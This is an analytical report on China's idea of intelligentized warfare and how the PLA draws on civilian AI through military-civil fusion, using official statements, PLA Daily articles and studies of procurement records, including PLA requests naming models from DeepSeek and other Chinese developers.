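# Intelligentized warfare and China's reliance on civilian AI through military-civil fusion

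## The two ideas and what Chinese leaders have said about them

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), called "intelligent warfare" in official English texts, is the form of war that Chinese military authors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to produce. The phrase began to appear in Chinese journals and newspapers around 2017, according to Masaaki Yatsuzuka of NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. It is the latest in a series of ideas about the kind of war the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, should prepare for. Under Mao Zedong, the PLA planned to draw stronger invaders deep into China and wear them down. After the Gulf War, it prepared under Jiang Zemin for local wars fought with high technology, and then under Hu Jintao for local wars in which information systems tie the whole force together.

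Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a state strategy to join China's defence and civilian sectors so that technology, talent and capital move between them. It matters to intelligentized warfare because much of the talent, data and industry that military AI would need lies outside the armed forces. Yatsuzuka argued in 2019 that the military power behind intelligent warfare depends on a nation's overall scientific and technological capabilities.

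### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

Chinese planners divide the modernization of the PLA into three processes. Mechanization means equipping the force with modern ships, aircraft, vehicles and missiles. One example is replacing an ageing escort ship with a new destroyer that has radar and guided missiles.

Informatization ("informationization" in official English) means linking weapons and sensors through digital networks so that they share data. With a data link, for example, a destroyer's crew can see an enemy ship that only a distant patrol aircraft has detected. They may be able to fire at it without detecting it on their own radar.

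Intelligentization (智能化) means using AI to process that data, support or automate decisions, and run unmanned systems. On the destroyer, software would merge reports from aircraft, satellites and other ships, distinguish warships from fishing boats, and propose to the captain which target to strike first and with which missile. A more automated version would also steer unmanned boats ahead of the ship.

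The boundary between informatized and intelligentized war is blurred. Yatsuzuka quotes a 2018 definition by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, who described intelligent war as integrated warfare that runs on the internet of things and uses intelligent weapons in every domain, including land, sea, cyberspace and an "intellectual" domain. Yatsuzuka added that it was unclear how far the PLA had worked out the difference between this and informatized war.

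The PLA does not finish one process before it starts the next. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019) that the PLA has to undertake all three at once, which makes the work harder but might let it leapfrog. On the destroyer, for example, targeting software has little data to use if the ship, or half the fleet, lacks a data link.

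### From civil-military integration to fusion

Every generation of party leaders has promoted some version of fusion, and the overlapping terms are easy to confuse. Air University's *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon*, a US Air Force reference guide, was written for this reason. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) begins its account in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合). Deng encouraged the state-owned enterprises that supplied the military to also make civilian and dual-use goods. This was meant to give the civilian economy the benefit of their capacity and make the defence sector more efficient.

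Hu Jintao introduced the present term, military-civil fusion, in 2007. Its use grew in the state's five-year plans. In *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, Fritz found the same pattern in Chinese academic writing and took this as a sign that the government's promotion had reached scholars. According to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that fusion would become a "national strategy", and the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, ratified the decision a year later.

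Deng wanted defence enterprises to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi mainly wants the civilian economy to strengthen the PLA, although benefits are still supposed to run both ways. McFaul and colleagues distinguish two aims. The first is technology transfer, with closer ties between the sectors giving the PLA access to the country's wider economic and technological resources. The second is competition, and the government has tried, with mixed success, to lower the barriers that keep civilian companies and institutes from bidding for defence contracts. Xi calls the intended result an "integrated national strategic system". Kania (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described fusion as a grand strategy for making economic development and military modernization strengthen each other.

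Semiconductors show why the old direction of technology transfer, from defence to civilian industry, no longer suited the PLA. Yifei Zhu's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion* (Institute for Security and Development Policy, 2026) describes a sector that the military dominated under Mao and that has become largely civilian-led under Xi. Once a field's leading engineers and factories are civilian, defence enterprises have less technology to share and need more from civilian firms.

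### Official statements from 2017 to 2026

In January 2017 the Politburo created a central commission, headed by Xi, to oversee fusion, which was already a national strategy. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing AI. According to Yatsuzuka, the State Council intended AI technology to be convertible between military and civil use, and wanted the new generation of AI to strongly support command and control, military simulation and defence equipment. The plan came from the civilian side of government, and it ties civilian AI to military use more directly than any later official text in this sequence.

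In his report to the party's 19th National Congress that October, Xi called for "speeding up development of intelligent military", as quoted in English by Yatsuzuka, who noted that debate in China about an intelligent army suddenly became active afterwards. Xi also called for closer military-civilian integration in the report and told the party to "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", a passage reproduced in the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration*. The two demands appeared in separate passages, and Xi did not say that military-civilian integration was the way to develop an intelligent military.

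The next major text was a defence white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). It runs to 27,000 Chinese characters in six sections, according to *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019), a release notice from the state news agency Xinhua. A short passage on intelligent warfare lists AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things as technologies that are entering military use faster. It says that war is evolving towards its informationized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese wording, 智能化战争初现端倪, is a little stronger and means that the first signs of such warfare are already appearing.

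In the following paragraph, which is less confident, the State Council Information Office conceded that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needed better informatization, faced the risk of technological surprise, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The document's targets were to "generally achieve" mechanization by 2020, basically complete military modernization by 2035, and have world-class forces by mid-century. China's leaders were therefore asking the PLA to speed up intelligentization before it had finished mechanizing.

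Governments seldom volunteer that their forces are behind, which makes the admission more credible. But the State Council Information Office also had a reason to emphasize the gap. In the section on spending, it argued that the defence budget still fell well short of what the country's security required, and a lagging army supports that case. Kania read the whole paper as signalling and propaganda that nonetheless contained real information. The point about mechanization is more solid because it includes a target date, while "far behind" is a loose comparison that describes the PLA of 2019.

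The white paper contains very little on civil-military integration. Its passages on intelligent warfare do not mention fusion in either language. The Chinese term appears in the description of the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then held the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units and tested new technology. The State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国防* (2019), the Chinese text of the paper, calls for that force to develop according to the strategic requirements of "体系融合、军民融合", the second half of which is the standard term for military-civil fusion. The official translators rendered that term as "aligning civil and military endeavors", so searching the English text for "fusion" misses it.

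Yatsuzuka also points to the paper's account of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, whose duties include promoting civil-military integration in science and technology. The section on spending contains a general commitment to "the coordinated development of national defense and the economy", and the logistics passage gives civilian services a supporting role. The sentence on the Strategic Support Force comes closest to connecting the two ideas, since Yatsuzuka reports that observers considered this force central to the PLA's intelligent warfare. The paper itself does not link the force to intelligent warfare.

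Seven years later, on 30 July 2026, Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on military modernization, where Sun Zheng, an officer from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, gave the lecture. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that Xi called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the network information system, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". In the destroyer example, that would mean better data links together with the software and uncrewed boats. The word "gradually" implies that an intelligent force was still to be built nearly nine years after the Party Congress.

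Xinhua's fuller Chinese account of the session, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), contains a passage directly relevant to fusion that the English report leaves out. In it, Xi calls consolidating and improving the integrated national strategic system and capabilities the "necessary path" (必由之路) to high-quality military modernization. He asks for better institutions for work that involves both military and civilian authorities, and instructs central ministries and local governments to give the armed forces strong support. The term 军民融合 (military-civil fusion) does not appear. Xinhua may have left the passage out only to shorten the English text, since other passages are missing too. Still, this is the second time that the English version gives less emphasis to the civilian side than the Chinese one.

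### The decline of the word "fusion"

By 2026 the absence of the term "military-civil fusion" was no surprise, because earlier official documents had also omitted it. It had appeared in the premier's annual work report to the legislature from 2014, but Ho reported in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* that Premier Li Keqiang left it out in 2020. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) notes that it was also missing from the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025. The party's communiqué on that plan did include a call to "build an integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which the defence publisher Janes interpreted as another way of describing fusion.

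Liza Tobin, who was China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, attributes the decline to American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China, referring to Washington's decision to talk about fusion far more in the later part of the first Trump administration. The timing fits her explanation, but she can only infer what Beijing concluded from a policy whose intent she knew from the American side. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear, but judge that Beijing's goals for reforming the defence sector have stayed the same.

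Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, says the leadership shelved fusion by the end of the 2010s amid foreign criticism. In his account, its successor is national strategic integration, a "bigger and bolder" effort to unite the most strategic parts of the economy, technology and security. He dates the new term to 2017 and thinks officials kept it obscure until 2022, probably to avoid foreign scrutiny. It became prominent after Xi used it at the National People's Congress in March 2023. But in his 2017 Party Congress report, Xi used the language of fusion and of integrated national strategies together, and presented integrated strategies as the result he wanted from fusion. It is therefore safer to conclude that the aims continued, though the report doesn't settle whether the effort has grown, as Cheung also claims.

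More recent texts also link economic and technological development to military strength. In late 2025, party documents and commentaries turned to "new quality combat forces" (新质战斗力), a term for combining emerging technology with military capability. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* connects the term to the party's plan for a national system that fuses economic progress with military strength. In August 2026, China overhauled its National Defence Mobilization Law for the first time in 16 years. *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, explains that the law now defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, and that it brings in advanced technology and emerging fields. The law carries more weight than a slogan, but it is about preparing civilian resources in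 peacetime for rapid conversion in war, not the PLA's everyday purchases of AI.

Official texts are good evidence of what the leadership wants and which words it will use in public, but poor evidence of practice. When Xi asks for more military use of unmanned technology, the request does not show whether any unit has received it, whether it works, or whether a private company or a state-owned defence enterprise built it. Repeated requests add little, since leaders repeat an instruction whether or not it is going well. The word "fusion" faded from the plans while the aims continued, so its absence from the white paper's lines on intelligent warfare cannot show that the PLA expected to manage without civilian AI. Documents that would settle more of these questions are not public. The PLA does not publish its military strategic guideline, which according to Yatsuzuka typically sets out operational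 doctrine, unit formations and training, and Kania thought the PLA unlikely ever to release either the guideline or its operational regulations. Outsiders have to work from what PLA authors publish, including the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, and from the contract notices that PLA buyers post.

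## What Chinese military authors write about AI and civilian industry

PLA officers and researchers write about future war in the theory columns of PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, and in technical journals on subjects such as missiles, radar and command systems. They describe the AI they want, the obstacles they see and, less often, where the missing technology should come from, but their writings don't commit the PLA to any course.

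### How intelligentized war would work

Much of the theory is about speed. PLA authors want AI to shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In January 2025 two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command proposed a method they called "order dispatch". Commanders would issue a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the strikes. Planners would no longer assign a weapon to each target in advance. In the destroyer example, the software might assign the strike to a missile battery ashore instead of the ship if it rated the battery more likely to sink the target. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) quote the proposal in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of Chinese military writing for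 RAND, an American research organization.

By July 2026, PLA Daily had reported a demonstration of a similar system. In *“专属数据池”涵蓄智胜动能*, Li Jianwen (2026) describes watching units claim simulated targets the way food-delivery riders claim orders, while the commander chose from responses the system suggested. The comparison comes from civilian business, but Li doesn't mention any delivery company's software.

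Unmanned systems would do much of the fighting. Zeng Haiqing, a major general in Henan province, expects cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft to divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences by their numbers. Wang and colleagues report that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) predict unmanned systems will match crewed ones in number and later become the "main actors" in war.

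PLA authors disagree about how much people would still get to decide. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a PLA Daily article from November, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) describe a progression in which a person first approves each step, then supervises and intervenes when necessary, and eventually may be outside the loop altogether. They would also replace central control with rules written in advance, so that many small "micro-decision centres" can act on their own. Commanders would then exercise control mainly by writing the rules, although the three also call for human checks wherever the system has low confidence in its output.

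In August, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) had taken a more cautious line in *把握军事智能体建设规律*. They wrote about military AI agents, systems that can identify targets and plan actions without direct human control. They wanted people to stay in the loop and the PLA to specify which steps a person must lead.

Chinese military theorists also regard the enemy's mind as a battlefield. About 370 military theory articles in PLA Daily from 2023 focus on four uses of AI: situational awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations, which aim to change what enemy troops, leaders and citizens perceive and believe.

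A hope of catching up quickly underlies all this. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission when the theory took shape, saw AI as a chance to overtake rivals "on the curve" (弯道超车). The phrase comes from motor racing, where a trailing driver may pass the leader at a bend. A change in military technology offers a similar chance because the leader's advantage in older weapons counts for less. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a PLA Daily column of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) used the same phrase to warn that anyone who is slightly slow will hardly get another chance to overtake.

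### The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*

*Science of Military Strategy* is a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, which trains senior officers. Its 2020 edition describes mechanization as the foundation of modernization, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. It also recasts the reserve and the militia as forces for support and sustainment. Civilians with technical skills can serve alongside the PLA through the militia, so this change concerns the help they would give in wartime and has little bearing on who develops the PLA's AI in peacetime.

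The 2020 edition omits an earlier warning about technology traps, in which a strong military hypes a technology so that its rivals waste money on it. The omission is consistent with greater confidence in AI, but one deletion is weak evidence, since editors cut text for many reasons.

Readers outside China disagree about how much weight the book deserves. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict. Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, treat it as a textbook, not a war plan. Clay and Lee have the better case, because the book gives informatization the leading role and calls intelligentization a "direction," which implies that the PLA has not reached it yet. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute,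 also publishes a separate work under the same title, so the university's edition is only one statement of Chinese strategic thought. Still, as a textbook for senior officers, it shows which ideas the PLA wants them to learn.

Mayer also connects the book to civilian AI, expecting the PLA, under military-civil fusion, to bring models such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek into its research, wargames and decision support. The textbook is older than DeepSeek, so this connection is his own forecast. He cites an article about China's nuclear programme for the general claim that fusion turns civilian breakthroughs into military applications.

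### What surveys of PLA writing have found

The shortages that PLA authors describe in 2026 are not new. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious technical barriers to military AI, including trouble with data. The 2023 articles in PLA Daily contain similar doubts about unreliable or biased data, malfunctions and enemy manipulation.

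The RAND survey by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The research articles came from 16 journals, some of them published by PLA institutions. Others, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, are prominent in China's wider AI research community, and PLA-affiliated researchers often publish in them. This shared literature links military and civilian scientists, though much more loosely than a contract would.

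Wang and colleagues found research on every stage of the kill chain. PLA-affiliated authors had worked on recognizing radar jamming, sharpening underwater images, tracking ships, planning missile trajectories and predicting what an approaching drone is meant to do. Others were trying to merge data from different domains, coordinate swarms and keep data links working under interference. Studies of weapons far outnumbered studies of logistics, partly because of the choice of journals. Journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures* naturally publish work on weapons. Wang and colleagues had to rely on abstracts or summaries where the journals did not offer full text online.

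The kind of publication affects which worries appear. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, but the 2023 PLA Daily articles and Sheng and colleagues (November 2026) discussed both. An officer writing a theory column has more reason to raise these subjects than an engineer writing about radar jamming.

Published theory may also differ from what the PLA does. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperating swarms. In January 2026, after the period they surveyed, Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. These tests go beyond theory, but they do not show that combat units have the system or that it would work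 under jamming.

PLA authors complain about the same gap. Zhang writes that some units have received new equipment but still plan from old experience and use intelligent platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. He calls advanced equipment without connected data or trained people "technological ornaments" (科技摆件). Li Shuwu (2026), in *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, wants to use AI to turn military theory into modules that units can combine and test.

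*军规先于算法*, published in PLA Daily in October 2026, also cautions that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability. It observes that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by technology alone. It describes intelligentized warfare as 初现端倪 ("beginning to emerge"), the same phrase the defence white paper used seven years earlier.

### Why the theory points towards civilian industry

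The argument from intelligentized warfare to civilian AI has five steps, and PLA authors state the first three more clearly than the last two.

1. Faster war with more unmanned systems requires AI that can recognize targets, suggest plans and coordinate machines. PLA authors state this throughout.
2. Such AI requires algorithms, computing power, data and physical platforms, together with people who understand them. Kong and colleagues list the four technical elements, and Zhang asks for people who know both algorithms and tactics.
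3. The PLA is short of several of these things. Its authors admit shortages of usable data, computing capacity and trained personnel, and they describe algorithms that perform poorly when data is scarce.
4. Civilian companies and universities have much of what is missing. PLA authors hint at this, but analysts outside China usually supply the detail.
5. The PLA therefore has to obtain it from them, through fusion or some other arrangement. This is mostly an inference by outsiders.

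In March 2025, a major general in the Central Theater Command said of future wars that "we must seize the opportunity of our country's vigorous economic development" and strengthen research in fields such as AI and big data. Wang and colleagues quote the remark to explain "new quality combat power", another translation of "new quality combat forces". The general ties military AI to the wider economy, but in this remark he does not say whether companies or the PLA's own institutes would do the research.

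In *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效*, a PLA Daily article of 26 November, Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin (2026) call on military planners to coordinate military and civilian resources ("统筹军地资源") and propose a standing mechanism for coordination between the two sides ("军地协同"). The character 地 means "locality" and covers local governments as well as companies and universities, so the passage is weaker evidence of reliance on technology firms than the English translation suggests. Xia and Gao do not use the term military-civil fusion or name a company, and neither do Sheng and colleagues or Kong and colleagues in their articles on combat systems and military AI agents.

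Wang and colleagues describe how civilian AI could reach PLA logistics. Chinese factories already use AI to manage stock, and they consider it "reasonable to expect" that the PLA will transfer these advances through civil-military fusion. They suggest that software for commercial self-driving vehicles could go into military trucks, and that China's dominance of the drone market could help with resupply. These uses are plausible because moving boxes through a warehouse is much the same task for an army as for a retailer. However, the forecast is RAND's, and Wang and colleagues found the PLA's own academic literature on transport relatively sparse.

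### Shortages and the remedies PLA authors propose

Civilian industry can help least with the military's shortage of data. Sheng and colleagues write that the data for military AI comes from combat, training, exercises and trials. Wang and colleagues found that researchers lacked real-world data on underwater environments and complex air combat. An internet company may have billions of street photographs, but it has few sonar recordings of submarines. The researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements, generating synthetic data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples, most of which PLA institutions could do themselves.

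The PLA also has data it cannot use. Du Jiyong, Liu Weibin and Song Zhifeng (2026) acknowledged in October, in *找准智能化条件下数据治理着力点*, that a considerable share of stored military data goes unused. Incompatible formats, differing standards and old systems hinder use of the rest. The unit Li visited had kept yellowing maps, handwritten intelligence reports and old data disks in a warehouse for years before it built a cloud platform to hold their contents.

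Some of the obstruction is institutional. Liu Fang, Zou Zongren and Wang Lingshuo (2026) reported in *锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* in June from a base of the Information Support Force, which the PLA created in 2024 to develop and run its network information system. When the base tried to connect other units to a shared cloud, some officers regarded the data as their own property, and one asked why the base was taking over his unit's resources. Better database software from a civilian supplier could not settle a dispute between PLA units over who controls the data.

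Civilian help seems more plausible for algorithms and the software and chips they run on. Kong and colleagues insist that China keep core technology "自主可控" (under its own control), including algorithm frameworks, chip design and basic software. This policy usually aims to end dependence on foreign suppliers, so products from Chinese companies could satisfy it. Since the chip sector is now largely civilian-led, meeting this demand would probably involve civilian firms, though Kong and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

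PLA units develop some software themselves. In October 2026, Tian Xipeng and Lü Desheng described in *我军基层建设底盘更稳活力更足* how air force pilots had used AI to develop two programs, including one that measures how far a shot lands from its target. The same report describes a navy submarine-rescue unit that worked with researchers at a civilian university to improve its magnetic sensors and ship-based drones, which made searches much more efficient. The report doesn't identify the university or give the terms of the arrangement, and rescue is very different from the automated strikes described in the theory. Still, it describes work that took place, whereas most of the articles only recommend what the PLA should do.

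Du and colleagues admit a shortfall in computing power and propose a shared pool. The PLA would draw extra capacity from it during exercises and emergencies, and use the idle machines to train models at quieter times. Du and colleagues also suggest exploring "computing power as a service", an idea familiar from commercial cloud computing. *聚焦“新基建”夯实作战支撑*, published in PLA Daily in September 2026, applies another term from the civilian economy, "new infrastructure", to combat support. Economic planners use the term for facilities such as data centres and advanced networks.

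This vocabulary shows that PLA authors follow civilian practice, but not who would own the machines. Du and colleagues want strict secrecy when units share data, which would make a commercial cloud hard to use for sensitive work. The PLA could still buy the hardware from civilian manufacturers and run it in its own buildings.

The last shortage is of officers who can work with AI. The PLA has long criticized its commanders for the "five incapables", among them an inability to judge a situation independently or manage unexpected events. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users of an AI model must also ask suitable questions and understand its limits, because the model cannot take responsibility for an action. Most of the remedies Wang and colleagues collected are internal, such as standard courses, a library of example cases and better career incentives. Xia and Gao want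 the PLA to recruit talent as well as train it, but do not say where the recruits would come from.

A group of researchers suggested in 2025 that China first apply AI in major national construction projects and temporarily transfer PLA personnel to work on them. They would return with practical experience of working alongside AI. Wang and colleagues go further and judge it highly likely that the PLA will address its personnel problems through outsourced procurement or external training.

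## What purchasing records show about civilian suppliers

The PLA posts many of its purchases online, which lets outsiders see who supplies it. A request for proposals describes what a buyer wants and invites bids. If a navy laboratory wanted software to pick out warships in satellite images, its request would set the required accuracy and the deadline. An award notice later names the winning company or institute, usually with the price.

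The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an early study of purchasing records in 2021, based on a sample of 343 AI contracts from 2020. McFaul and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, to their knowledge the largest set in any public analysis. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years.

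### How researchers sort the notices

To separate AI contracts from ordinary ones, McFaul and colleagues first searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then classified each matching notice twice, once by checking its title against a longer keyword list and once by having an OpenAI language model compare the notice with a written definition. A person resolved any disagreements between the two results.

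The definition covers hardware that may use AI, as well as data collection and processing, so a contract for a drone or a data platform can count. The totals therefore overstate purchases of AI in the narrow sense, but they leave out all classified contracts, which probably include much of the most sensitive work.

McFaul and colleagues also sorted suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent organization if the subsidiary's website named one. They relied on companies' own disclosures, and they expect many nontraditional vendors to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The category is therefore broader than private companies, and much broader than companies with no defence connections.

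### State enterprises, universities and nontraditional vendors

In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Group | Organizations | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
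| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of state enterprises is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from the total, and their contract count is an estimate from the published values. The averages cover only contracts with a stated price, which leaves out about a fifth of the companies' contracts and more than a third of the research institutions'.

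Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state enterprises took about 63 percent of the disclosed money. The gap per organization was even wider, averaging roughly $6 million for each state enterprise and $415,000 for each nontraditional vendor. Research institutes that belong to state enterprises won $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors together. One of them, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use big data. Its parent, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts in total.

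Contract value is a better guide than contract count to who builds the PLA's larger systems, and by value the old suppliers still dominate. The count shows how widely the PLA buys smaller items. Even by count, eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the Seven Sons of National Defense, the universities closest to the defence sector, won 114.

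These comparisons leave out the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract each, which McFaul and colleagues did not classify. These organizations account for about two-fifths of the notices. Three-quarters of the repeat winners with fewer than ten contracts were nontraditional vendors, so many of the single winners probably were too. The study may therefore understate the civilian share of contracts, though it would take many small awards to change the civilian share of total contract value much.

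The study also reports that the three groups won at similar rates. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, research institutions 61 percent and state enterprises 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state enterprises face little competition, but they acknowledge that the bidding data is incomplete, because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids. If small companies bid for 100 contracts, won 20, came second or third on 13 and finished lower on the other 67, the notices would show 20 wins from 33 bids. That is 61 percent, the same rate the notices could show for a group that won 61 of 100 contracts.

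The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in the first year to 1,249 in the second, or about 20 percent, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The comparison is limited to those months because a batch from early 2023 is missing. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. Some of the growth could come from PLA units posting more of their purchases. The sums are also small relative to China's military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. Notices with a stated price totaled $535.5 million over the two years.

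### Whether fusion brought these suppliers in

Most of the nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds started after 2010, and 73 date from 2015 to 2017, around the time Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. They have strong reasons to bid for small jobs. After a company completes a public contract, the PLA may invite it to bid for unadvertised work, often at better margins than civilian customers offer. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies.

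This timing fits both the fusion policy and the rapid growth of China's technology industry in the same years. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion is responsible, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. A company might have sold drones to the PLA because the government lowered a barrier or because the company had begun to make good drones. To tell these apart, researchers would need comparable records from before the reforms, or evidence that particular companies bid because a rule had changed.

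Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is the clearest example of what military-civil fusion is supposed to achieve. It sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. However, much of Tengden's expertise and capital came from the state. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company.

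### iFlytek Digital and Shanghai Jiao Tong University

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It grew out of iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition and translation, which also helped build voice surveillance for the Chinese government. One of the 20 contracts was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System", a use close to iFlytek's civilian products. Another was for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", which is nearer to the command software that PLA authors write about.

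iFlytek Digital's ownership shows how hard it is to classify suppliers. The company was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues state that they count iFlytek Digital as a nontraditional vendor because it doesn't report any state ownership or affiliation. Its contracts are good evidence that speech technology developed for civilian markets reaches the PLA, but weaker evidence that the PLA has opened its purchasing to outsiders.

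Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a leading centre of AI research, won 15 contracts. One of them, listed in a November 2023 notice, was for research on a "bidirectional control method" for a neural-network decision-making module. The contract's title does not indicate what the module would control. The university counts as civilian because no military or security agency supervises it, but it has signed cooperation agreements with state-owned aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and its president publicly promoted its work on military-civil fusion in 2022.

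Some universities with weaker defence ties also won contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organization in Canberra, rates Chinese universities by how closely they work with the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not assessed the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings while navigating. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute had not assessed, won a contract for prototype hardware to help swarms navigate together. These projects are small, but they address problems that PLA journals describe as unsolved.

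### What the PLA asks for

The requests show what the PLA hopes to get from these suppliers. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, which make up the first half of the kill chain. The targeting software in the destroyer example does this work. Many requests concerned submarines. They included systems to recognize submarines from sonar data and to map the sea's temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels.

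Other requests were for command systems, including one that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another request described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages and replace the faces of people in videos. Many purchases were routine. One security project called for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

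Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting with prototypes and has low expectations of each one. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also think the PLA describes sensitive needs openly to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. This is plausible, since a state enterprise with long-standing PLA contacts could receive the same details privately. But many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excluded the newest companies.

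A request is weaker evidence than an award, because the PLA may never find a supplier. Even an award does not show that the product worked or that troops use it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to systems the PLA adopted. They also withhold references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading.

### Civilian language models

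The PLA can use civilian AI without buying anything from the developer, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight large language models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A PLA unit can hire a contractor to install a model on an isolated network, and the award notice will name the contractor. This may help explain why only five of the 338 repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

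The requests often name the model. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate texts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another called for DeepSeek in a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek and other models to a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attacks and defence.

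More recent notices name more developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes records from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. As early as October 2024, a PLA buyer wanted models from the Beijing company Zhipu for an office network. In May 2026, a planned software project required four model families, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to work offline. IANS also mentions a July notice for a cyber range, but its wording is so close to that of the Anhui request that the two may concern the same project.

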